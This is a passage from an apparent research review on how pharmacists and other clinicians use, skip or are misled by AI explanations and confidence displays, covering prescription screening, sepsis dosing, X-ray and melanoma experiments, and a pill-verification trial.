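| 5% | 2 points | 1,000 | 333 minutes |
| 5% | 10 points | 200 | 67 minutes |
| 5% | 30 points | 67 | 22 minutes |
| 50% (as in the think-aloud study) | 10 points | 20 | 7 minutes |

Whether 67 minutes is too long depends partly on what else the pharmacist could do with the time. In the Chinese crossover study, where 29% of prescriptions were wrong, the junior pharmacists working alone caught about one wrong prescription every 15 minutes, so reading explanations would be a poor use of time by comparison. If only 2.6% had been wrong, as at the first Seoul hospital, pharmacists working at the same speed and catching the same share of errors would have needed about 163 minutes to catch each one, and reading explanations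 would be the better use of time.

The amount of harm matters just as much. Spending 67 minutes is easy to justify if it prevents a serious bleed, but not if it prevents a duplicate laxative. A pharmacist usually can't tell in advance which advice is wrong but does know which drugs are dangerous, so it makes sense to read the explanations for chemotherapy and anticoagulants and skip many of the others.

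But pharmacists don't know the other numbers in the rule, and experience may mislead them. If each reading has a 0.5% chance of catching an error, someone who skips 100 explanations has a 61% chance of missing nothing that reading would have caught. Even if an error gets through, the pharmacist may never hear about it. Skipping therefore seems safe, and the time saved is obvious every day. This could produce the kind of habit that Naiseh and colleagues saw, even where reading would be worth the effort in the long run.

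Most of their reasons for skipping explanations fit the rule. Participants who found explanations long or obstructive objected to the time they took. Those who found them obvious or irrelevant doubted that reading them would help catch a mistake. Misapplying explanations fits the rule less well, because participants who did this, like the medical students who looked without taking in what they saw, had already spent the time and gained little from it.

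Naiseh and colleagues put more weight on mental shortcuts. They draw on a theory of persuasion in which people process information either slowly and reflectively or quickly and with little thought, and they suggest that clinicians under time pressure tend to do the latter. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe skipping explanations as a strategic choice, although they accept that people may weigh the effort against the benefits subconsciously. The two accounts overlap but imply different remedies. Explanations that are more useful and take less effort to use should change the behaviour of people who choose to skip them, but people who skip out of habit may not notice the improvement.

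### Whether lack of time causes skipping

The remark that staff are "too busy to validate each decision" is a prediction about clinical work. Naiseh and colleagues gave participants no queue, deadline or interruptions, so the study can't show what happens when people are busy.

Their results do show that people skip many explanations even without time pressure. Each session lasted 50 to 60 minutes and covered ten prescriptions. Even if the closing interview took a third of that time, participants had more than three minutes for each prescription, longer than the junior pharmacists in the Chinese crossover study took without a tool. Participants who rush at work may still have rushed through the session out of habit.

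It's hard to tell whether participants in the study skipped explanations more or less often than they would at work. The patients were invented, so mistakes could harm no one and participants had less reason to read. But they also couldn't phone a colleague or see the patient, as they said they normally would, which should have made the explanations more valuable. Half of the advice was wrong, which also made each explanation more worth reading than it would be with a reliable tool, although participants couldn't have known this at the start.

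The claim that busy staff skip more explanations is plausible but unproven. An experiment could test it by giving pharmacists similar prescriptions, with two minutes for each in one session and six in another, and recording how long they looked at the explanations. If they skipped explanations equally often in both sessions, hiring more pharmacists would not get the explanations read.

iQ HealthTech, a health-technology firm, and a Bournemouth University fund for research students paid for the think-aloud study. A firm in this field might welcome the conclusion that better design could solve the problem. The main result is not very flattering to AI explanations, though, so there is no obvious sign that the funding influenced it.

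### When clinicians want an explanation

People who skip explanations may still like having them available. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, describes the pharmacists and doctors in the Bournemouth research as generally favourable towards explanations, but also sceptical. *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 54 medical professionals, most of whom preferred to have an explanation when an AI system looked for growths in images of the bowel. They compared two kinds of heat map, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the result. Thirty respondents thought one kind would be useful in practice, three chose the other and 14 wanted both. The survey measured what people said they would like, and few people would refuse an explanation if it took no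 extra time or effort.

Interviews can show more about when an explanation is worth reading. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. The interviews covered a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead and shows the three main factors behind each prediction. None of the 14 had used AI-driven decision support at work, and three had no experience with any computer-based decision support.

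Six of them said that the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. A nurse said that choosing a bed for a patient needed less explanation than diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. This fits the maze experiments, where explanations helped only when the task was hard. It also suggests that a screening tool could leave out the explanation for a routine order and offer one for an unusual combination of drugs.

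Rahman and colleagues also conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Only two of the 14 raised this point when discussing the need for explanations, so there is little evidence for it. The idea is plausible because beginners have more to learn from the reasons, but they may also be less able to tell when the reasons are wrong.

Seven of the interview participants thought that explanations could help busy clinicians by relieving mental overload or prompting safety checks. One nurse said that during mental overload it would help to have something that could "sort through more information and facilitate a clear direction". Seven participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and a doctor warned that a slow one would distract from the patient. Whether busy clinicians welcome or resent an explanation may therefore depend on how much work it saves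 or adds.

Advice that clinicians find convincing isn't always right. Twelve of the 14 participants said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their understanding of the patient. This is reasonable up to a point, since a tool that contradicts an expert is often wrong. But it also means that an explanation that repeats a clinician's mistaken view will seem trustworthy, which resembles the confirmatory search in the Bournemouth study. Four participants said a plausible explanation could either reinforce or challenge their view.

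Rahman and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more to participants than the explanation did. They showed participants two cases in which two methods gave different explanations for the same correct prediction. In one case, only the first method identified the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. Participants weren't greatly concerned, because they would have examined the patient either way. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

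In intensive care, that may be a safe response, since the patient is nearby and an unnecessary visit has little downside. But a pharmacist working from the record can't check a prescription by looking at the patient, and wrongly rejecting one may delay treatment. None of the 14 participants was a pharmacist. The tool's predictions were also correct in both cases, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would have noticed an error.

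Some users do seem to read a tool's explanations. *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)* describes tests of an antimicrobial prescribing aid in which prescribers regularly used the citations and the displayed clinical rationale. The citations led to clinical guidelines, which a prescriber can check without knowing how the model works. Someone who consults a prescribing aid has probably also chosen to ask for help, whereas a screening tool explains flags that the pharmacist didn't request. The tests were simulations, so they don't show whether prescribers would keep using the citations after months of use.

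Clinicians may well stop reading explanations as they get used to a tool. Rahman and colleagues expect explanations to matter most when a tool is new, and less as clinicians learn from experience that it is reliable. They interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe this change, but their expectation agrees with the fading interest that Naiseh and colleagues observed. Relying on a tool's track record saves effort as long as its accuracy stays the same. If a software update or a change in the hospital's patients makes the tool less accurate, the explanations might contain the first clues, but the most experienced users may have stopped reading them by then.

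## What explanations do to prescribing and screening decisions

A pharmacist can read an explanation and still make the same decision, or a worse one. In the experiment closest to a pharmacist's work, explanations made clinicians much more likely to follow correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. Experiments on other medical tasks mostly found smaller benefits, and in some, people followed wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation.

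### Forty-one clinicians screening prescriptions

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, tested the mock screening tool from the Bournemouth research on 26 doctors and 15 pharmacists in the UK. Each participant screened ten prescriptions for invented patients and decided whether to follow the tool's recommendation. Two prescriptions had no explanation, and two had each of four types: local, example-based, counterfactual and global. In every pair, the tool's recommendation was right for one prescription and wrong for the other.

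The cases were borderline, as in the think-aloud study. Participants took 15 to 20 minutes to complete all ten, including a short trust questionnaire after each case. That is at most two minutes per prescription, much closer to a working pharmacist's pace than the think-aloud sessions were.

| Explanation | Agreed with the tool | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
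|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Local | 70% | 71% | 90% | 49% |
| Example-based | 68% | 72% | 90% | 46% |
| Counterfactual | 70% | 73% | 93% | 46% |
| Global | 71% | 72% | 93% | 49% |

Naiseh and colleagues report the rates of agreement and of correct decisions. Because exactly half of the advice was wrong, anyone can work out the other two columns from these:

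- right advice followed = agreement + correct decisions − 50%
- wrong advice followed = agreement − correct decisions + 50%

Based on the unrounded figures, participants shown counterfactuals followed 69.5 + 73.2 − 50 = 92.7% of right recommendations (38 of 41) and 69.5 − 73.2 + 50 = 46.3% of wrong ones (19 of 41). The counts for the other kinds of explanation are also whole numbers, but those for the cases without an explanation aren't. With 41 agreements and 49 correct decisions, participants would have followed 24½ right recommendations, so one of the published figures must be slightly off, though an error of one decision hardly changes the rates.

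The derived rates agree with the researchers' test, which found no significant difference in how often participants accepted wrong advice with and without explanations. The explanations greatly reduced under-reliance, while over-reliance stayed about the same or rose slightly.

With explanations, agreement with right advice rose by at least 30 percentage points, while agreement with wrong advice rose by six to nine. Participants apparently used the explanations to recognise good advice rather than simply becoming more agreeable, perhaps because the explanation pointed to a blood result that they could then see was a real problem. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong advice.

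The researchers report the test on trust ratings as F(4, 324). The second number should be the number of conditions minus one, multiplied by the number of people minus one. With five conditions and 41 people, it should be 4 × 40 = 160, but 324 is 4 × 81, the value for 82 people. The analysis seems to have treated each person's two ratings per condition as coming from two different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The tests on decisions may have the same problem. The rise in agreement with right advice, from about 25 of 41 to 37 or 38, is large enough to be convincing anyway. The rise in agreement with wrong advice is only two to four decisions and could be chance.

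The large gain may have another cause. Eight of the ten prescriptions had an explanation, so participants may have distrusted a recommendation without one because it looked incomplete. They followed only about 60% of correct advice when it came without an explanation. People might accept more advice from a tool that never gave explanations. The experiment also had no condition without the tool, so it can't show whether the advice itself improved on the clinicians' own judgement.

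Participants' ratings poorly predicted which explanations helped. On a five-point scale, they rated counterfactuals the easiest to understand (3.6) and global explanations (2.2) barely easier than no explanation (2.0). Yet they made nearly the same number of correct decisions with either type of explanation. In interviews, some participants worried that a counterfactual changed one blood result without showing whether the change carried risks or would affect other results.

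With 41 participants, this is still one of the larger experiments of its kind. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations of medical decision support, and most of them had fewer than 25 clinicians. But the experiment's results combine doctors with pharmacists, so it is unclear whether the 15 pharmacists responded differently.

### The same clinicians with a better or worse tool

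Few hospitals would buy a tool that was wrong half the time. The derived rates roughly estimate what would happen with other tools if clinicians followed right and wrong advice as often as they did in the experiment.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Correct decisions, no explanation | Correct decisions, counterfactual | Correct decisions if clinicians accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 91% | 95% |
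| 10% | 60% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% (the experiment) | 60% | 73% | 50% |
| 86% (flags at the first Seoul hospital) | 60% | 59% | 14% |

Explanations would help most with a reliable tool, because nearly all of its advice would be right and the explanations would lead clinicians to reject less of it. Even then, clinicians who read counterfactual explanations would do slightly worse than those who accepted all the advice without checking it. They would do better only if more than about 12% of the advice was wrong, because only then would they catch enough wrong advice to make up for the right advice they still rejected.

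Explanations would bring no benefit with the Seoul flags, because most of those flags were false and there was little correct advice for clinicians to accept more often. This calculation is crude, since people who see mostly false flags soon learn to expect them, and a flag that prompts a closer look is weaker advice than a recommendation to reject. But a hospital whose pharmacists see mostly false flags should not expect the gains that Naiseh and colleagues measured.

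### Doctors choosing drugs and doses

Explanations had less effect when doctors chose a treatment themselves. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. A simulated tool recommended a drug, and a third of its recommendations were wrong. Some came with no explanation. Others came with one of three kinds:

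- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes
- a list of four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to it
- rules of thumb written by experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia

| | No explanation | Placebo | Four facts | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with right advice | 0.394 | 0.357 | 0.397 | 0.390 |
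| Average score with wrong advice | 0.298 | 0.311 | 0.262 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without the tool. Correct advice did not significantly raise their scores with any kind of explanation. Incorrect advice lowered their scores, and the drop was statistically significant when the advice came with the four facts.

The experiment gives good evidence that wrong advice does harm and that explanations did not prevent it. It is weaker evidence that explanations make wrong advice more harmful, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. The score with the four facts was clearly below the unaided score, but not clearly below the score for wrong advice with no explanation. Each clinician also saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation. The rules of thumb came closest to preventing the harm, perhaps because a psychiatrist can compare a rule about insomnia with the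 patient's symptoms, but the difference could be chance.

Most clinicians seem to have ignored the tool. Accepting every recommendation would have given them a score of 0.667, almost twice what they scored when using it. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. Yet the more familiar clinicians rated the recommendations as more useful.

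Doctors can move a dose part of the way towards a recommendation, so experiments on dosing can detect smaller effects. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied 86 intensive-care doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors set hourly rates of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for each of 16 patients. They saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's suggested dose, or that dose with a list of the patient facts that most influenced it.

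Seeing the AI's dose changed the average fluid rate by 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 ml an hour when the explanation was added. The vasopressor dose changed by the same amount with and without the explanation. Doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons. The dose alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. After a few patients, doctors may have settled into a habit of using or ignoring the explanations, much as clinicians did in the Bournemouth think-aloud study. Some doctors also complained that the listed facts made no physiological sense. This problem is hard to fix, since an AI may be useful because it finds patterns that doctors don't recognise. Nobody knows the right dose for each patient with sepsis, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's influence was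 good or bad.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive-care clinicians using a tool based on the same sepsis model. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions but no more likely to agree with the tool. Many followed one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. A screening tool that offers only "confirm" or "reject" leaves pharmacists less room to negotiate, although they can still ask the prescriber for a lower dose.

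The kind of explanation mattered more in an experiment on ordering blood products before surgery. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) had 63 surgeons and physicians make each decision before and after seeing an AI's result. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values. This finding is useful to developers who want clinicians to adopt a good tool, but acceptance alone can't show whether clinicians became better at judging when to trust the AI.

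### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Doctors can be very good at rejecting dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients. They examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed an AI's suggested doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could change their own doses. For each patient, the researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

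Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with far too much or too little of at least one drug. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones.

The explanations don't seem to have produced this result. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from the 19 doctors who wore eye-tracking glasses. These doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. That difference could easily be chance, though the researchers acknowledge that they had too few doctors to rule out a real effect.

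The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They probably recognised an extreme dose immediately and didn't need to find out why the AI had suggested it. But every recommendation came with explanations, so the experiment can't show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have stopped without them.

In one of the two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse then tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to change their decision. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. The doctors were under no time pressure and spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, more than twice the length of a pharmacist's two-minute check.

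### Fluent text and over-reliance

Written explanations can persuade people more than they should. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images with an AI that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone, with a heat map of the important parts of the image, with a written explanation, or with both.

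When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a text explanation were about six percentage points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map, and seven points less accurate than those who saw both. Text did the most harm when its clinical facts were mostly correct but the suggestion was wrong. Participants were then ten points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

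The same thing could easily happen in prescription screening. Given the false platelet count of 60, a tool could quote the record and the treatment protocol correctly and still give the wrong advice.

Participants liked the text explanations best. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made the two equally accurate. The written format may be part of the appeal. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted written explanations more than SHAP charts, and the format often mattered more than the content.

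*Which explanations do clinicians prefer* uses the term "white box paradox" for persuasive explanations that create unwarranted trust. The clearest example is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and an AI gave correct advice on ten of them. When the AI showed only its prediction, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points if the prediction was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. Adding an explanation from a language model increased the gain to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1.

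Because the AI was usually right, the text still helped overall. Predictions with the text raised accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for predictions alone. Compared with showing only the prediction, adding the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the advice was wrong, so the text would have done more harm than good with a model that was wrong more than about 42% of the time.

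Doctors were harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw the prediction alone. But this resistance may partly reflect how hard the task was. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, reports that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

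By contrast, step-by-step explanations improved radiologists' accuracy in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, and some also received advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

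The model was also more accurate when asked to reason in steps. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain version, so a radiologist who simply copied it would have gained five points. Nobody copied it completely, so copying could explain at most five points of the advantage, and the remaining two or so might come from the explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background, the advantage over the plain version was no longer clearly different from zero. An explanation may still have helped some radiologists spot errors, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of a more accurate model.

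### The seconds an explanation adds

Some experiments measured how much longer people take when an explanation is on the screen. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) studied 87 optometrists who decided whether patients with glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, should see a specialist within three months, within a year, or not yet. Some cases came with only the AI's recommendation, while others also included either the three facts that counted most according to SHAP, or a scorecard that added up points for each risk factor.

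| Task | No explanation | With an explanation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis doses | 79 seconds | 83 seconds | 4 seconds (could be chance) |
| Glaucoma referral | 28 seconds | 33 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Chest X-ray, heat map | 36.0 seconds | 39.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Chest X-ray, text | 42.8 seconds with text, against the same 36.0 | | 6.8 seconds |
| Chest X-ray, both | 43.1 seconds with both, against the same 36.0 | | 7.1 seconds |

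For a pharmacist screening 240 prescriptions in a shift, five extra seconds on each would add 20 minutes, and seven would add 28. Reading an 80-word explanation every time would take much longer, 80 minutes, but the explanations in these experiments were short and some participants may not have read them. The step-by-step explanations for the radiologists averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at the same speed, or two-fifths of a two-minute check.

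The five seconds did little to improve the optometrists' accuracy. They made the right referral in 58% of cases with the bare recommendation, 60% with the three facts and 62% with the scorecard, and these differences could be due to chance. All three were higher than the 51% they achieved without AI, but lower than the AI's 80%.

They accepted 77% of the wrong advice when it came with no explanation. This rose to 92% with the three facts and 85% with the scorecard, although the increase with the scorecard was not statistically significant. Because one recommendation in five was wrong, the overall agreement rates imply that they accepted about 71% of the correct advice with no explanation, 75% with the three facts and 78% with the scorecard.

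The three facts would lead optometrists to follow about three more right recommendations and three more wrong ones per 100 decisions. These effects would largely cancel out, which explains why accuracy barely changed. More than half of the optometrists liked the scorecard best, and only 2.3% chose the AI without explanations.

### Why the results conflict

The table shows what happened when researchers added an explanation to the same kind of advice. The measures differ, so only the direction and rough size of each change can be compared.

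| Task | Advice that was wrong | Change with right advice | Change with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription screening | 50% | Agreement rose from 60% to 90–93% | Agreement rose from 40% to 46–49% |
| Choosing antidepressants | 33% | No clear change in score | No clear change in score |
| Glaucoma referral | 20% | Agreement rose from 71% to 75–78% | Agreement rose from 77% to 85–92% |
| Moles and melanoma, untrained people | 17% | Accuracy gain grew from 9 points to 10–13 | Accuracy loss grew from 15 points to 15–21 |

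The share of wrong advice strongly affects whether explanations help overall, as the melanoma figures show, but it doesn't explain how readily people accept wrong advice. In a student thesis on COVID-19 admissions, Orlowska found that clinicians followed 86% of explained advice, although only half of it was right. Even if they followed all the right advice, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong advice. In the screening experiment, where half of the advice was also wrong, clinicians accepted less than half of the wrong advice.

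Part of the difference comes from how much people trusted advice that came without an explanation. The screening participants rejected about 40% of correct recommendations when they saw no explanation, which left plenty of room for improvement. Optometrists rejected fewer, so there was less for explanations to improve. The psychiatrists mostly ignored the tool whatever it showed them.

Expertise seems to protect people from bad AI advice, but years of practice are a poor measure of expertise. In the sepsis dosing experiment, more experienced doctors followed the AI about as closely as others did. In the bedside simulation, junior and senior doctors stopped similar shares of unsafe doses, although the juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% versus 28%). The protection probably comes from knowing enough about the particular case to judge the advice without its explanation. A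 pharmacist who specialises in cancer may reject bad advice about chemotherapy but accept equally bad advice about a rare heart drug.

How obvious the error is may matter even more. The intensive-care doctors rejected most of the unsafe doses because researchers had made them extreme. The optometrists saw real mistakes, from cases that two different models had both got wrong. Even without an explanation, they accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, which suggests that the patients' results were themselves misleading. Most of these mistakes were false alarms, and a cautious optometrist might well refer such a patient anyway.

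Prescription errors also range from obvious to hard to detect. A pharmacist would probably reject a recommendation to approve ten times the usual dose of morphine, whatever explanation came with it. But if a tool has inferred the wrong reason for an anticoagulant, as the Seoul system did for about one prescription in nine, its explanation could still show the correct dose, the correct kidney result and a real limit from the drug's label. The pharmacist would have to know why the patient is taking the drug to see that the limit applies to a different disease.

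## Confidence displays as a quicker kind of explanation

A pharmacist can read a confidence display in well under a second, so it might help when they have no time to read a paragraph of reasons. The most detailed evidence on how pharmacists use one comes from the University of Michigan, where researchers built an AI tool that identifies pills in photographs. They tested it on medication verification, not prescription screening. Pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference picture of the prescribed drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle, taking less than ten seconds on average.

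The results therefore apply only loosely to screening. In the Michigan experiments, both pictures are on the screen, so a pharmacist who doubts the tool can check by looking again, whereas one who doubts the rejection of a chemotherapy prescription may have to search the patient's record or ring the laboratory. The experiments can show how pharmacists react to a sign of uncertainty, but not whether it would prompt them to do this slower checking.

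### How the tool produces its confidence

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, describe a neural network built from about 433,000 photographs of filled bottles from a mail-order pharmacy. A neural network normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same photograph, so one run can't show how stable the answer is. The researchers made the answers vary with a technique called random dropout:

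1. The software runs the photograph through the network 50 times, and each time it switches off a different random selection of connections.
2. Each run produces a probability for every drug product the network knows.
3. The software averages the 50 runs and identifies the pill as the product with the highest average.
4. If that product is the prescribed one, the tool recommends accepting the bottle. Otherwise it recommends rejecting it.
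5. A histogram (a bar chart of how often each value occurs) shows the 50 probabilities for the identified product.

When all 50 runs give a high probability, the pharmacist sees a single green bar. When the probabilities vary between runs, the bars spread out and include yellow and red.

*Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* (2026), a scoping review, summarises focus groups in which pharmacists asked for checkmarks, confidence scores and pictures of the pills that the AI had confused, but worried about having too much on the screen.

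All the pharmacists who had AI help saw a checklist of four features: the imprint stamped on the pill, its colour, its shape and its score (the groove for splitting it). Each feature had a green tick if it matched the prescribed drug and a red cross if it didn't. Half of the pharmacists also saw the histogram. A red cross beside the imprint shows the pharmacist where to look, so the checklist is already a very short explanation, although Lester and colleagues call it "black-box" advice when it appears alone. Their trial therefore tested what a confidence display adds to a very short explanation rather than to a bare recommendation.

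The histogram shows how sure the model is about which drug is in the bottle, whereas the pharmacist wants to know whether it is the prescribed drug. Suppose the prescription is for drug A and the model gives a 48% probability to drug B, 47% to drug C and 5% to drug A. The histogram for drug B would look very uncertain, even though the model gives a 95% probability that the bottle contains the wrong drug. The Michigan papers describe the histogram in both ways, so the pharmacists may also have confused the two questions.

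### Thirty pharmacists and 6,000 bottles

Thirty US pharmacists each checked 200 bottles online between January and May 2023, 100 with AI help and 100 without, in random order. The researchers randomly assigned 15 to the checklist alone and 15 to the checklist with the histogram. Of every 100 bottles, 24 contained the wrong pill.

The model is normally 98.5% accurate, so a pharmacist would see only one or two mistakes in 100 bottles. The researchers deliberately included photographs that the model had got wrong, which lowered its accuracy to 79%. Its advice was right for 82 bottles in 100, because in three cases the model mistook one wrong pill for another and still correctly recommended rejecting the bottle.

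| What was in the bottle, and the advice | Bottles | Correct without AI | Correct with checklist | Correct with checklist and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI advised rejecting it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI advised accepting it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI advised accepting it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI advised rejecting it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
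| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues have very weak evidence for their conclusion that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong pill. Only two bottles in each set tested this, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions about such advice. The histogram group got 25 right and the checklist group 23, a difference that chance could easily produce.

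Pharmacists couldn't have spotted the AI's errors on those two bottles from the histogram. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* and report that the display indicated high certainty when the AI approved the wrong drug. It also showed a solid green bar for all 60 correct approvals. If the histogram helped with the two wrong approvals, it must have done so by making pharmacists more cautious in general.

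There is some sign of that caution. From the published percentages, it is possible to work out how many mistakes of each kind the pharmacists made per 100 bottles:

| | Without AI | Checklist | Checklist and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills accepted | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Right pills rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

The histogram group let through about half as many wrong pills as the checklist group, but rejected more right ones. If wrong pills are common, that is worthwhile in a pharmacy, because a needless second look does far less harm than giving a patient the wrong drug. But if only 1% of bottles contained the wrong pill and the AI's advice was nearly always right, pharmacists using the histogram would catch about four more wrong pills in 10,000 bottles and reject about 500 more right ones. At a minute each, the extra checks would take more than eight hours.

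It's also unclear whether the histogram caused the extra rejections. Most of them involved correct pills that the AI had approved with a solid green bar, so any doubt the histogram caused must have carried over from other bottles. The histogram group rejected these bottles about as often as pharmacists did without AI. One or two unusually careful people among the 15 could account for much of the difference.

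False alarms misled both groups. Without AI, pharmacists wrongly rejected 5.4% of correct pills. When the AI wrongly advised rejection, they rejected 18.8% of correct pills with the checklist and 13.8% with the histogram. Part of this increase may come from the photographs, because the set used without AI was different and the false alarms came from ones the model had misjudged.

### A second or two

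The histogram group decided faster than the checklist group in all four situations, by an average of 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. When the AI correctly advised rejection, the histogram group took 5.4 seconds and the checklist group took 6.3. For false alarms, the times were 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. The checklist group was no faster than pharmacists working without AI.

This difference may also come from the pharmacists rather than the display. The histogram group was about seven years younger on average (36 versus 43) and had fewer people with more than 20 years' experience. The analysis allowed for each pharmacist's usual speed, but with 15 people in each group, it's hard to separate the display's effect from differences between the groups.

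Even if the gain is real, it is small. Lester and colleagues cite an average of 1,215 prescriptions a week at a US community pharmacy in 2022. Saving one second on each would free about 20 minutes a week. In prescription screening, one second is less than 1% of a two-minute check, so a confidence display could save useful time only if it let the pharmacist skip a search of the record.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025) reports where the same 30 pharmacists looked, based on webcam recordings. They looked at the histogram for a median of 0.27 seconds, so it was readable at a glance. They also paid attention to it, unlike many of the explanations in the Bournemouth think-aloud study. In half of the tasks where the histogram appeared, it was the last thing the pharmacist looked at before deciding.

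Pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for at least as long with the AI's displays as without them. The median was 0.80 seconds without AI, 0.80 with the checklist and 0.92 with the histogram. They also looked for longer when the advice was wrong (1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81). The researchers interpret longer looks as extra mental effort and suggest that the histogram may overload people, but a pharmacist should look harder at the pill if the advice might be wrong. The photographs with wrong advice were probably also harder to judge, because the model tends to confuse pills that look alike.

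The same trial thus led to opposite recommendations. Lester and colleagues favour the histogram because decisions were faster and fewer wrong pills got through, while the eye-tracking paper favours the simpler checklist. The eye-tracking data can't show which display is better, because the recorded looks add up to only about two seconds of a decision that took five or more, and the average length of a single look barely changed between displays. The team registered the trial only after running it. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low, but warned that late registration does not stop researchers from changing their outcome measures.

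### What happens to trust

After each bottle they checked with AI help, the pharmacists rated their trust in the tool from 0 to 100. Kim, Marshall and colleagues report that the histogram group trusted the tool more by the end. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) on a test that looked for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

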